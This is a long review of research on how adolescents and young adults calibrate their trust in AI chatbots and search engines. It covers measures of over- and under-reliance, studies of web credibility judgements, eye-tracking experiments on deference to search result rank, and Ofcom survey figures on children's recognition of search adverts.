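# How young people calibrate their trust in AI chatbots compared with search engines

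## What calibrated trust means and how it is measured

Trust calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a source and how often that source is right. A well-calibrated reader accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones, or at least checks them. Calibration has become a pressing question for adolescents (people aged about 10 to 19) because they now look things up in two different ways, both of which can mislead them. A search engine such as Google returns web pages for the reader to choose among, while an AI chatbot such as ChatGPT, a program that has learned patterns of language from huge amounts of text, writes an answer itself. *Use and perceptions of Artificial Intelligence among adolescents in Bradford, England* (Yap, Orben and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,443 pupils aged 12 to 15 in the 2024/25 school year, and 36.6% reported using generative AI for schoolwork at least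 weekly.

Trust in a machine is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. The idea comes from research on machines. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) begins with accidents such as that of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours because its crew did not step in when the navigation system failed. It contrasts these with cases such as that of paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. The ship's crew trusted the automation too much, while the mill operators trusted it too little.

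### Trust, reliance, credibility and trustworthiness

Jaidka and Cai (2026), in *Why we believe chatbots*, define trust in a chatbot as the willingness to accept and act on its output without checking it. Trust in this sense is an attitude, while reliance is the behaviour of using the answer. Trustworthiness is a property of the source and depends on how accurate and honest it is. Credibility is how believable a person judges a source or message to be. Metzger and Flanagin (2015), in *Psychological Approaches to Credibility Assessment Online*, stress that it exists only as a person's judgement, so two readers can disagree about the credibility of the same page. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) also distinguishes perceived from actual trustworthiness.

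Suppose a pupil asks a chatbot when a treaty was signed, and the chatbot gives the wrong year. On this question it is untrustworthy, but she finds the reply credible because it reads like an encyclopedia entry. If a teacher asked, she would say that she doesn't trust chatbots. But the homework is due in ten minutes, so she copies the date. Lee and See's model allows for this, because an attitude leads to behaviour only through an intention, and time and effort can intervene.

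Real students describe much the same thing. For *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight computer science graduate students aged 18 to 32. The students trusted their human teachers more than AI but turned to AI more often because it was always available and nobody would judge them. One said AI was "terrible at math" but also said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option". The sample is too small and narrow to show how common this is.

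The Bradford survey is much larger and covers minors. In it, 39.4% of pupils said they trusted AI answers "not at all" and 47.5% said they never verified them, though these may not be the same pupils. Non-users may account for part of this pattern, since 26.5% of the sample never used generative AI and could truthfully give both answers. Boys reported both more trust and more checking than girls, which is harder to attribute to non-users and is odd if checking simply reflects distrust.

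### What the three interfaces show

A young person with a question may see a ranked list of links, a results page with an AI-written summary above the links, or a chatbot's answer. These formats differ most in what they show about where a claim came from.

In a ranked list of search results, each entry shows its page title and site name, so readers see who published a claim before they read it. Being listed doesn't certify a page as reliable, and readers have to compare the pages themselves. Jaidka and Cai observe that a badly worded query tends to return visibly poor results, which lead the user to rephrase it, whereas a chatbot answers a badly framed question with few signs that the framing was off.

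An AI summary reverses the order, giving the reader the claim first, in a text that may blend several pages, and the origin second, through whatever source links the search engine attaches. Metzger and Flanagin had already noticed that a news aggregator, which gathers material from many places, may itself come to look like the source. Researchers also have to keep up with changes in the format. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) had to monitor the layout of Google's AI features throughout their experiment because Google changed it often.

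A chatbot without web search has no page to show because it composes its reply from patterns in its training data. Choi, Bak and colleagues point out in *College Students' Credibility Assessments of GenAI-Generated Information for Academic Tasks* that this is also why it can fabricate references. A chatbot with web search fetches pages before it answers and can link to them. A link is better evidence than none, but the reader has to open it to see whether the page supports the sentence. When Yazan and colleagues prepared answers using GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, with web search, some of the links did not work, and the model gave both right and wrong answers to the same questions.

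### Two routes to a judgement

A reader can judge the credibility of any of these screens carefully or quickly. Metzger and Flanagin call the careful route analytic. It involves double-checking facts, looking for support on other sites and considering several views. The quick route, which they call heuristic, relies on gut feeling or surface cues such as page design. Which one a reader uses depends on motivation and ability. Someone making a medical decision has far more reason to check carefully than someone looking up a band, but motivation is not much use without the knowledge and time to do it.

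In a survey of 3,991 US adults that Metzger and Flanagin report, respondents used both routes, and a nationally representative survey of US children aged 11 to 18 gave similar results. Quick judgements based on simple rules are sometimes as good as laborious ones, depending on whether the cue used is related to accuracy.

Trust in chatbots is difficult to calibrate. Choi and colleagues interviewed 25 US college students aged 18 or over between April and June 2023, and found that they used cues including the chatbot's tone and version. Jaidka and Cai argue that such cues carry no independent information about whether the content is right, because the same system produces both. A chatbot can write a false sentence as smoothly as a true one. Smooth writing still persuades people through processing fluency, which is how easy a text feels to read and understand. In one experiment Jaidka and Cai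 cite, people judged statements in an easy-to-read font truer than the same statements in a harder one.

### Four outcomes, and two pupils who look alike

Researchers have traditionally sorted reliance by whether the answer is right or wrong and whether the person accepts or rejects it, according to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies of AI advice (Raees and Papangelis, 2026).

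| | Person accepts the answer | Person rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Answer is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

Checking has no cell of its own. What counts is the decision that follows the check. To compare people or interfaces, researchers need rates:

- Over-reliance rate = wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers seen
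- Under-reliance rate = right answers rejected ÷ all right answers seen
- Discernment = share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

Discernment equals 100 points minus two error rates, the percentage of right answers a person rejects and the percentage of wrong answers they accept. Someone who accepts every right answer and no wrong ones scores 100, and someone who accepts both kinds equally often scores zero.

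Two hypothetical pupils, Maya and Leo, see the same 25 chatbot answers, 20 right and 5 wrong. Each accepts 20 of the 25. Leo then attends a lesson on how unreliable chatbots are and becomes half as likely to accept any answer, right or wrong.

| | Maya | Leo | Leo after the lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 20) | 19 | 16 | 8 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 5) | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Share of all answers accepted | 80% | 80% | 40% |
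| Over-reliance rate | 20% | 80% | 40% |
| Under-reliance rate | 5% | 20% | 60% |
| Discernment | 75 points | 0 points | 0 points |
| Correct decisions (of 25) | 23 | 17 | 11 |

Maya and Leo each accept 80% of the chatbot's answers, which matches its accuracy, so on average both trust it the right amount. But Maya accepts the right answers, while Leo is as likely to accept a wrong answer as a right one. Leo lacks what Lee and See call resolution, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. They treat resolution as separate from calibration, but this report counts it as part of calibration, so only Maya is calibrated in the sense used here. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) similarly treats calibration as recognising reliable and unreliable situations and adapting to each.

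After the lesson, Leo makes 14 bad decisions instead of 8, and he is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A study that counted only accepted errors would still report a success, because his over-reliance has halved. When people trust a source less, they tend to accept fewer wrong answers but reject more right ones. Whether this helps overall depends on how often the source is wrong.

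Something close to this happened in an experiment by Yazan and colleagues with 199 adults aged 19 to 78. Participants answered six multiple-choice questions with help from a GPT-4.1 chatbot that gave the wrong answer to three. Each additional standard deviation of trust in chatbots multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.7 when the chatbot was right and by about 0.7 when it was wrong. Across all the questions, trust had no detectable effect on accuracy, because the chatbot was set up to be wrong half the time. With a more accurate chatbot, the more trusting participants would probably have scored higher than the others.

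It is just as easy to mistake a rise in acceptance for better judgement. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised a combined score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The explanations made people somewhat more likely to follow the advice, but this effect did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice, so there was no sign that people had become better at telling the two apart.

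### What each measure misses

Few studies report all of these rates, and researchers use the terms loosely. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) notes that trust calibration and appropriate reliance are different concepts, but that researchers measure them in largely the same way, by counting how often people follow the AI. Other studies do not count this at all.

The easiest way to measure trust is with a general rating scale. In *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 153 Chinese middle-school students a 12-item scale with statements such as "I believe that chatbots will act in my best interest". The score measures how favourably a pupil regards chatbots, but it cannot show calibration because no item refers to an answer that was right or wrong. A single score also averages over differences between tasks. The upper secondary science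 students in *From initial trust to critical reconstruction* (2026) readily accepted AI help for brainstorming and summarising, but were far more cautious about experimental design or anything likely to come up in an exam.

Ratings partly predict behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of .425 between people's stated reliance on an AI system and how often they followed its recommendations, so stated reliance explained less than a fifth of the variation in behaviour.

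Credibility ratings come closer to measuring calibrated trust because they concern a particular text. A high rating is still ambiguous unless participants rate both true and false versions of the text, so that the gap between the two ratings measures discernment. People may find a passage believable but not use it. Credibility ratings also cannot replace trust ratings, because the two can diverge within a single experiment.

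Researchers can measure behaviour directly by planting errors in a chatbot's answers and counting how many people accept them. The test also needs correct answers, because otherwise a participant who rejects everything would get a perfect score. Even then, someone who accepts a wrong answer may have believed it beforehand, in which case the chatbot changed nothing. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 deal with this by having people answer first, then see the advice, then answer again. This isolates the influence of the advice but is less realistic, since a pupil often asks a chatbot because she has no answer yet.

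Overall accuracy, which 16 of the 22 studies report, can be high even when a pupil accepts every answer. In the example above, a pupil who did so would make 20 correct decisions out of 25, three more than Leo. Planted errors are also more frequent than the errors pupils are likely to meet on ordinary questions. Yazan and colleagues had planned to take all six questions from a set that earlier AI models had answered badly, but wrote five themselves after finding that current models could answer most of the set.

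The remaining measure, checking behaviour, appears to be largely separate from trust. In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users, more than half of them aged 18 to 24, and found a correlation of .01 between trusting a chatbot's answers and double-checking them. Each was measured with a single self-reported item, so a weak link could have gone unnoticed, but a strong one is unlikely.

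Browsing logs are better evidence of checking than self-reports. Yazan and colleagues used a browser extension to record which pages their 199 participants opened. Eighty-two participants consulted sources other than AI on all six questions, and 63 did so on none. There was no detectable difference in how often participants looked elsewhere when the chatbot was wrong and when it was right, and opening more non-AI pages did not predict a correct answer. A count of checks is informative only if the researcher also knows which of the chatbot's answers were wrong and what the person decided after checking.

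## How adolescents judge whether a web source is credible

Researchers were studying how young people judge web pages long before ChatGPT existed. Readers can judge a page by features such as its design, address, logo and perhaps an author's name, but whoever made the page controls nearly all of these. Better evidence, such as who pays for the site and what other people have found out about it, is usually elsewhere on the web.

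### The cues adolescents use and the ones they neglect

Adolescents often mention a web page's appearance when they explain why they chose it. Brown and Gummerum (2025), in *Trust issues*, asked English 11- to 20-year-olds how they had chosen between web pages. Most of the answers concerned looks, colour, readability or the amount of detail, and more than 60% of participants didn't mention accuracy. They answered after the experiment, so some may have invented reasons for a choice they barely remembered.

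The Stanford History Education Group's *National Study of High School Students' Digital Skills Paints Worrying Portrait* reports that much the same cues swayed American high school students, who relied on a site's appearance, its domain name (the part of the address that ends in .com or .org), its "About" page and the amount of information on it. In TeachLab's *Joel Breakstone*, a podcast interview, the group's director says that some students checked individual facts in an article and, if those were right, trusted the whole article. A site that sets out to mislead can easily pass this test by mixing true statements with slanted ones.

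Some adolescents judge sources by cues that have almost no connection with accuracy. Brown and Gummerum cite a study by Coiro and colleagues in which 12- and 13-year-olds looked for a copyright symbol. About 20% of the pupils understood better criteria, such as the author's expertise or agreement between sources, but most had trouble finding the evidence. Farooq, Rutland and McGuire (2025), in *The Role of Harm, Misinformer Age, and Information Scrutiny on Adolescents’ Trust*, also point to adolescents' preference for trusted peers over more credible sources.

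Adolescents mostly neglect who is behind a site and what others say about it. To find out, they need lateral reading, which means leaving the page to check other sources. Schools can teach this habit, and it may matter more as imitations of expertise improve. *Trust, Deference, and Doubt* (Ghiara, Floris and colleagues, 2026), a study of 130 Italian high school students, argues that scientific expertise and persuasive pseudoscience are becoming harder to tell apart online.

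### The Stanford national study

Between June 2018 and May 2019, the Stanford group tested 3,446 high school students from 16 school districts in 14 US states. The sample matched the demographics of the country's high school students, according to Stanford News' *High school students are unprepared to judge the credibility of information* (2019). The researchers gave students real online material to evaluate instead of asking them what they usually did.

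Each response earned zero, one or two points, according to Timsit's *A new Stanford study shows young US 2020 voters are really bad*. Two points required a sound judgement supported by good reasons. The study had six assessments but only five distinct tasks, according to the News Literacy Project's *Study*. The table combines these two accounts with NEA Today's *Students Still Can't Tell Fact From Fiction on the Internet* (2020).

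| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Decide whether a Facebook video was strong evidence of voter fraud in the 2016 Democratic primaries (the footage came from Russia) | 8.7% of responses earned full marks; 52% of students called the video strong evidence |
| Decide whether a climate website was reliable (fossil fuel companies funded the group behind it) | Under 2% earned full marks; over 96% earned none |
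| Evaluate a tweet by the advocacy group MoveOn as evidence of gun owners' views | Under 1% earned full marks |
| Tell advertisements from news stories on the homepage of the magazine *Slate* | About a third of students could |
| Compare a National Rifle Association text with Wikipedia's page on US gun politics as a starting point for research | At most a third of responses earned any marks |

Fewer than 3% of responses across all the tasks earned full marks, according to NEA Today. Only three students traced the video to its source, although a quick search turned up articles that debunked it. In the climate task, the researchers even reminded students that they could search online.

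These marks measure how well students reasoned, not whether they believed the source. On the video task, at least two-thirds of responses scored zero, but only 52% of students accepted the video as strong evidence. So at least one student in seven didn't accept it and still scored zero, presumably because they gave poor reasons. The video and the climate site were both misleading, so neither task could measure how often students reject a trustworthy page.

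### Brands, authors and the .org mistake

Unlike the Stanford students, who knew they were supposed to evaluate something, the students in *Trust Online* (Hargittai, Fullerton and colleagues, 2010) heard no mention of credibility. In 2007, the researchers sat beside 102 first-year students at the University of Illinois at Chicago, all aged 18 or 19, and gave them about a dozen everyday tasks, such as finding a map of Darwin's voyage or advice on emergency contraception. The students could use any website and explained their choices as they went.

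Brands guided much of what the students did. Almost all of them (98%) mentioned a brand, most often Google, and over a quarter said they had picked a site because it was the first search result. One student said of a page on Microsoft's encyclopedia, "It's on Encarta, it looks like it's pretty reliable." Relying on a brand in this way can make sense, because readers can know something about a well-known encyclopedia's record. A search engine's brand is less help when the reader knows nothing about the site the engine led to.

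Hargittai and colleagues found that only 10% of the students in their sessions mentioned a site's author or the author's credentials, and none of them checked, even when they had just said they should. In an earlier survey, the same students had said they checked who the author was at least sometimes, with an average of 3.3 on a five-point scale. The researchers found no relationship between students' survey answers about checking and what they did in the sessions.

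That is a reason for caution about more recent interviews. In *Navigating Nutrition Information in the Digital Era* (2026), university students said they looked at who had posted dietary advice and compared it with other sources. They may well do so, but the interviews alone can't confirm it, since the Chicago students said similar things.

Some of the Chicago students trusted .org addresses more than .com ones, apparently taking .org as a mark of quality. When the researcher asked one student why a site with résumé advice was credible, he replied, "Because it ends in org." Anyone can register a .org address, just as anyone can register a .com. Hargittai said in the university's press release, White (2010), *Young people give Google, other top brand search results too much credibility*, that most of the students didn't know this, though the paper itself gives no figure. A decade later, Breakstone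 noticed the same belief among the Stanford group's high school students, and the climate website that fooled many of them had a .org address.

### Choosing between an accurate page and a faulty one

Brown and Gummerum's experiment comes closer than either American study to showing how well young people separate good web pages from bad ones, because every participant saw both kinds. The researchers recruited 153 younger adolescents (aged 11 to 16, mean 13.7) and 222 older ones (aged 16 to 20, mean 18) from schools, colleges and a university in central England.

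Each participant read two pairs of web pages that the researchers had made about octopus intelligence and antibiotic resistance. In each pair, one page was accurate and the other contained four deliberate errors. In one pair the errors were typographical, such as misspellings. In the other they were semantic, meaning the sentences were correctly written but contradicted fact or logic.

Participants then answered four questions about each pair, using only what they had read. The two pages gave conflicting answers, so each reply showed which page the participant had relied on. Someone who chose at random would, on average, take two of the four answers from the accurate page. Distrusting both pages wouldn't raise a participant's score, because they still had to pick one.

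Older adolescents did slightly better than chance, and only when the errors were semantic. They took an average of 2.36 out of 4 answers from the accurate page, or 2.58 if they had first been prompted to think about accuracy, so even the prompted group took more than a third of its answers from the faulty page. Younger adolescents did no better than chance with either kind of error, even though they read slightly simplified pages.

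The experiment adapted an earlier one with younger children. Einav, Levey and colleagues (2020), in *Epistemic vigilance online*, tested 48 children aged 8 to 10, who reliably favoured the accurate page only when the other page had typing errors. Brown and Gummerum suggest that readers gradually stop judging a page by whether it looks right and start comparing its content with what they know. Alternatively, they suggest, adolescents may overlook bad spelling because it is so common on social media. The children also read from paper, while the adolescents read from a screen.

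The accuracy prompt was a short exercise in which about half the participants judged ten science headlines as true or false and learned after each one whether they were right. Similar exercises have made adults less willing to share false news, supposedly because people care about accuracy but forget to think about it. In this experiment, the prompt had no detectable effect on which page participants trusted.

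The prompt's effect on sharing is harder to interpret. Participants rated how likely they were to share each page with friends, from 1 (extremely likely) to 5 (extremely unlikely). For the faulty pages, younger adolescents averaged 3.24 with the prompt and 2.98 without it, so the prompt made them slightly less willing to share. Older adolescents averaged 2.88 with the prompt and 3.39 without it, so it made them more willing. But the paper's discussion section describes the opposite result for the older group. One of the two must be a mistake, and until someone resolves the discrepancy, the study is poor evidence about how prompts affect sharing among older adolescents.

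### Are young people simply gullible?

The studies suggest that teenagers have trouble judging sources, rather than that they believe nearly everything they see. Some did believe too much, since half of those in the Stanford study accepted the video. But nearly half of the Chicago students (48%) checked something they had found against a second site at least once, and several were wary of Wikipedia. Brown and Gummerum also describe an earlier test in which 83 of 125 students failed to recognise a satirical news article as satire. Some of them believed it, while others rejected it for irrelevant reasons such as its appearance or domain name.

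Adults also have trouble judging whether a site is credible. In the TeachLab interview, Breakstone describes a study that gave the same unfamiliar websites to first-year students at Stanford University, professional historians and professional fact-checkers. One site presented itself as the project of a nonpartisan think tank, but a public relations firm was behind it. Every fact-checker discovered this, compared with just over half of the historians and fewer than half of the students. The fact-checkers left the site almost at once to search for information about it, while the others tended to stay and read closely. The result suggests that a good education isn't enough to judge a site well, but it can't show how adults in general would compare with high school students, because historians aren't typical adults and the high school students weren't given this task.

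Recent studies of other groups have had similar findings. *A Multimodal Analysis of Online Information Foraging in Health-Related Topics* (2025) compared ten experts in finding and appraising information with ten novices during a ten-minute health search. Both groups noticed cues such as references and dates when they were present, but mostly ignored their absence. Australian parents in *Health Care and Health Information Access by Parents With Young Children* (2025) said they looked for government addresses, familiar sites and authors with qualifications. Some also said they compared three or four sites, which is a better habit if their reports are accurate.

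### Missing knowledge or missing effort

Brown and Gummerum's reminder did not change which pages adolescents trusted. Even when participants were told that the pages contained errors and asked to click on them, 45% of the younger adolescents who had received the reminder found no semantic errors, compared with 60% of those who had not received it. Participants who found more errors generally relied more on the accurate page, though among older adolescents this held only for semantic errors. Since a reminder should help adolescents who simply aren't trying, the problem seems to be more a lack of knowledge than a lack of effort, although a dull task on a screen may also have reduced their effort.

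The high schoolers in the Stanford study may have learned the wrong way to judge sources. Breakstone said that they "did what they've been taught to do". Many schools teach checklists that focus on the page itself, including its domain name and "About" page, so a student can follow one carefully and still be fooled. *In the age of fake news, Stanford study finds high schoolers unskilled* (Palo Alto Online, 2019) reports that students from poorer families and from homes where the family spoke a language other than English scored lower, while those whose mothers had more education scored higher. Unequal teaching could explain this, but so could differences in reading or background knowledge.

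Effort matters more when nobody asks adolescents to judge a source. The Chicago students who didn't check an author knew they should, and said so. But a researcher had asked them to look up a map or a résumé template, and little depended on the answer.

In *What Makes Students (and the Rest of Us) Fall for AI Misinformation?*, Wineburg and Ziv (2024) object to the advice that students should question anything that sounds "fishy", because students are still learning what is normal. In their example, a chatbot said that two or three British soldiers died at the Battle of Lexington, which opened the American Revolution. None did, but the claim sounds reasonable to anyone who doesn't already know that.

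A student who heeds the warning may become suspicious of everything, as Leo did after his lesson, which is also a calibration error. Such a student might refuse to use Wikipedia because anyone can edit it, although Wineburg and Ziv themselves recommend it for checking what chatbots say.

Suspicion is more useful when people have a reason for it. *Beware of vested interests* describes an experiment by Copeland and colleagues in which people judged whether conclusions followed logically from a set of statements. Some arguments came from a respected member of the community and others from a corrupt politician. Participants were better at rejecting invalid conclusions when they came from the politician, but the source made no significant difference to how well they recognised valid ones.

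## How far young people defer to the order of search results

Search engine users have to pick a page from a ranked list before they can judge it. Rank deference means choosing or believing a result because it is high on that list.

A click on the top result doesn't by itself show that a young person is deferring to the ranking. Suppose a pupil searches for the population of Peru and clicks the first result. This may be a sensible choice, because the first result has usually answered her questions before and trying it takes only a few seconds. Or she may have clicked before looking at the second result, without comparing the two. Deference to rank becomes a calibration problem when she sees a better result further down and still chooses the top one.

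*We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago* (Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski, 2018) cites an analysis in which the first search result received 31% of all clicks and the first five received more than two-thirds. People may click the top results because they trust the ranking, because the ranking is good or because they rarely scroll, and click counts alone can't separate these explanations. The paper also cites Schaer and colleagues, who found the top results only slightly more relevant than results much lower down. If that holds generally, a reader who stops at the top misses pages that are nearly as relevant and might have told her something different.

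### How eye tracking separates looking from choosing

Researchers can isolate deference to rank only if they know which results a person saw and break the usual link between a result's position and its quality.

An eye tracker uses a small camera to record light reflected off the cornea, and software works out from this where on the screen the person is looking. Researchers draw a box around each search result and count the fixations (moments when the eye stays nearly still) inside it. If a result has no fixations, the person almost certainly didn't read it. A fixation is weaker evidence that they did, since someone can rest their eyes on a result without taking it in.

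To test whether people choose a search result for its content or its position, researchers secretly change the order of the results. People who choose by content should click the same result wherever it has moved, while people who choose by position should click whatever is now at the top.

Secretly changing the order of the results is essential for telling deference apart from a preference for better results. In an earlier eye-tracking study that Schultheiß and colleagues describe, people looked at the second result for nearly as long as the first, but clicked the first far more often. This seems like deference, but if the results were in the search engine's own order, the first may simply have been better.

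### The Cornell experiment and its replication

*In Google we trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, 2007) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. According to The Cornell Daily Sun, 22 Cornell undergraduates each used Google for ten tasks, each of which was to find a particular website or a fact. One group saw Google's results in their normal order, a second saw the first two swapped, and a third saw the first ten in reverse.

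The first link got the most clicks in all three groups. Students who saw the reversed list seem to have noticed that something was wrong, because they spent an average of 10.9 seconds looking over the results, compared with 6.5 seconds for the normal order. But Pan and colleagues report that, even with this extra scrutiny, they succeeded less often than students with the normal list. Students in the swapped group spent only 5.8 seconds, so they showed no sign of having noticed anything.

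Swapping the first two results is a weak test of deference to their order, because Google's second result is often nearly as good as its first and readers may lose nothing by choosing it. Reversing the list is a much better test. But the study had only 22 students, about seven in each of three groups, all from one American university.

Schultheiß and colleagues repeated the experiment in April 2016 with 25 students in Germany, whose average age was 25.5. They used new tasks about Hamburg and Germany and reduced each page to ten plain links. The table shows results for Google's top-ranked link as it moved down the page.

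| Order shown | Position of Google's first result | Its share of first clicks | Average time viewing the results page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1st | About 80% | 16.5 seconds |
| First two swapped | 2nd | About 55% | 23.4 seconds |
| Reversed | 10th | About 50% | 37.6 seconds |

Clicks on the result Google ranked first fell from 80% to about 55% when it dropped one place, and to about 50% when it dropped to the bottom. Position therefore influenced these students, but they were closer to judging for themselves than to following the order alone. Otherwise the result would have got almost no clicks at the bottom, since nobody who saw the normal order clicked any of the last five links. Poor results also gained from a high position. Those Google had ranked sixth to tenth rose from no clicks to as much as 10% each when the reversal moved them into the top half.

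The researchers also asked the students to rate each result's relevance from 0 to 100. Position was a better predictor than relevance of where students looked, but relevance was a much better predictor of what they clicked. Position still had a statistically significant effect on clicking, so the researchers' conclusion that relevance, not position, was the crucial factor in clicks is a little too strong.

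The relevance ratings may also be biased because the students gave them after finishing each task. A student who had just found the answer on a page may have rated its search result as relevant for that reason, which would exaggerate how far relevance had guided the click. Pan and colleagues avoided this problem by using five outside judges, although Schultheiß and colleagues consider their own method more valid because the ratings came from the people who chose the results.

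Young people may have become less deferential between 2007 and 2016, but the difference between the two experiments could have other causes. Most of the German students were studying library and information management or a similar subject, and some had probably taken courses on web searching. Chance could also account for part of the difference, since each group had eight or nine people.

### Moving the best result down the page

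Guan and Cutrell, in *An Eye Tracking Study of the Effect of Target Rank* (2007), tested how far down a good result can go before people miss it. They tracked the eye movements of 18 adults aged 18 to 50 using MSN Search, Microsoft's search engine at the time. For each task, they put the best result in first, second, fourth, fifth, seventh or eighth place. Half the tasks asked for a fact and half for a particular website.

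For each participant, the best result appeared once in every position in each of the two kinds of task, so the paper's percentages can be converted into numbers of people out of 18.

| Position of the best result | Fact: looked at it | Fact: clicked it | Website: looked at it | Website: clicked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 17 | 16 | 18 | 14 |
| 2nd | 17 | 6 | 16 | 15 |
| 4th | 16 | 3 | 13 | 7 |
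| 5th | 8 | 3 | 10 | 6 |
| 7th | 7 | 1 | 10 | 6 |
| 8th | 4 | 0 | 10 | 4 |

When the best result for a fact was in eighth place, 14 of the 18 people never looked at it, so most of the failure to choose it came from not reading that far. But when the best result was in fourth place, 16 people looked at it and only three clicked it, so most of the failure there must have had another cause.

People were much better at picking the right result when they were looking for a website than when they were looking for a fact. When the best result was listed second, it got 15 clicks in the website searches and 6 in the fact searches. People can recognise a zoo's homepage from the name and address in the search result, but they often can't tell from two lines of text whether a page contains the fact they want.

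Guan and Cutrell suggest that people set aside their own sense of relevance and followed the ranking, because participants often lingered on the best result without clicking it. Participants also strongly expected to find what they wanted in the top five results, rating that statement 5.78 out of 7 on average. But much of this behavior could be reasonable. When the text of a search result doesn't make its relevance clear, its position is one of the few clues left, and opening the page to check takes little effort. The clicks show that people start at the top, but not that they believe what they find there.

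### Does a different layout help?

Starting with the top search results is riskier when the question is controversial and the top pages are poor. Kammerer and Gerjets (2014), in *The Role of Search Result Position and Source Trustworthiness*, asked German university students to advise a fictitious friend with Bechterew's disease, a rheumatic illness of the spine, on two competing treatments. Students had four minutes with nine search results for each treatment, then listed arguments for and against.

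The researchers ordered the results by trustworthiness, using rankings from 24 other students. Official institutions and specialist media ranked highest, while commercial sites and forum posts mostly ranked lower. Half the participants saw the most trustworthy results first and half saw them last. In one experiment, 40 students with an average age of about 25 saw an ordinary list. In the other, 40 students with an average age of about 23 saw the same results in a three-by-three grid.

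| Average per student | List, best first | List, worst first | Grid, best first | Grid, worst first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most trustworthy results opened, out of 3 | 2.53 | 1.53 | 2.35 | 2.28 |
| Least trustworthy results opened, out of 3 | 0.93 | 1.40 | 1.03 | 1.28 |
| Seconds spent on the most trustworthy pages | 130 | 89 | 124 | 113 |
| Arguments taken from the most trustworthy pages | 5.85 | 4.00 | 5.55 | 5.40 |

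(The first three rows are averages for each set of nine results.)

When search results were ordered from worst to best instead of best to worst, students opened one fewer of the three best sources for each treatment and listed about a third fewer arguments from the best pages. But they didn't rely on order alone. With the worst results on top, they looked at an average of 5.3 results before their first click, compared with 2.9 when the best came first. They then opened good, middling and poor sources about equally often, whereas they would have opened mostly poor ones if only position had mattered to them.

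In the grid, the order of results did not detectably affect what students opened or the arguments they listed. Kammerer and Gerjets think this is because a grid has no obvious beginning. Most students moved around it unsystematically and seem to have relied more on the name or type of site.

However, the grid helped only when the results were in a bad order. Students who saw the best results first did about as well with the list as with the grid. Kammerer and Gerjets hadn't told the students how the grid was arranged, and they warn that its benefit might shrink if users knew. Phone screens often have room for only one column.

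Other layouts have also reduced people's reliance on the top result. Kammerer and Gerjets describe a study by Resnick and colleagues in which most people using a list took the first result that seemed suitable, while at least half of those using a table looked at more results before choosing. In an earlier study, Kammerer and Gerjets grouped results under the labels objective, subjective and commercial. Students then opened fewer commercial results and more objective ones than they did with a plain list. Labels may be more practical than a grid because they give readers information about the source, but someone has to assign them correctly.

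### What children think the top results are

None of these experiments tested schoolchildren. The most useful figures on minors come from Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, which has surveyed children about search engines for years. Ofcom asks children what they believe about search results, so its figures are only indirect evidence of how far they defer to the order.

In a survey from about 2015, 19% of 12- to 15-year-olds who went online thought that anything a search engine listed must be true, according to 9to5Google's *Children too trusting of Google and YouTube, unable to identify paid ads*. Only 31% could identify the paid adverts among the results. The American Genius reports that fewer than one in five children aged 8 to 11 could do so, even though an orange box and the word "Ad" marked the adverts in the screenshot.

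In March 2025, Ofcom asked a milder question in a survey of 1,097 people aged 13 to 17 in Great Britain, reported in *Children and Parents* (2025). Among those who had recently looked something up with a search engine, 73% said they always or mostly trusted the information they found there to be true or accurate. This doesn't mean that belief in search results has risen sharply since 2015, because mostly trusting a source is very different from thinking that everything in it must be true. Mostly trusting a source is also reasonable if most of its information is right.

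The question about adverts is more revealing. In 2024, Ofcom showed 8- to 17-year-olds a Google search for trainers and asked why the top four results came first. All four were adverts. Children could pick as many reasons as they liked:

- 49% said that the results were adverts or that someone had paid for them to be there
- 43% said they were the most popular results
- 32% said they were the "best" results

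The last answer is closest to the belief that leads people to defer to the order of results, and nearly a third of the children gave it about results that companies had paid to put there.

Ofcom counts an answer as correct only if the child chose payment and nothing else. By that standard, 33% of children who used search engines answered correctly in 2024, down from 41% in 2022 and 40% in 2023. The decline was mainly among 10- to 12-year-olds, whose share of correct answers fell from 37% to 29% in a year, and 13- to 15-year-olds, whose share fell from 46% to 37%. Ofcom published a newer edition of its research in May 2026, so the 2024 figures may not show the current trend.

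The strict marking somewhat understates how many children knew that someone had paid for the results. About 16% knew this but were marked wrong because they also chose another reason. When Ofcom asked 13- to 17-year-olds why an actress had posted about a phone on Instagram, it accepted any answer that mentioned payment, and 73% were right. Ofcom concludes that teenagers recognise influencer marketing better than search adverts. They probably do, but the different marking exaggerates the gap.

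Teenagers' confidence in this skill is a poor guide to whether they have it. In the same survey, 93% of 13- to 17-year-olds said they could recognise online advertising, but by Ofcom's strict standard only 36% were confident and correct about the search results, while 57% were confident and wrong.

People don't reliably grow out of this weakness by their early twenties. YouthLink Scotland's *AI is on the rise* reports that in Ofcom's research with adults, 37% of 16- to 24-year-olds recognised the top results of a Google search as sponsored, compared with 59% of people over 65. The figure for all adults was 51%, and Digital Content Next gives 52% for 2026.

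### How strong is rank deference in adolescents?

The experiments suggest that position has a moderate influence on university students. It determines most of what they look at and a fair share of what they click, but many of them notice a bad order and work around it. In Hamburg, about half the first clicks still went to the result Google had ranked first when it was moved to the bottom of the page. Similarly, only a minority of Hargittai and colleagues' Chicago students said they had picked a site because it came first.

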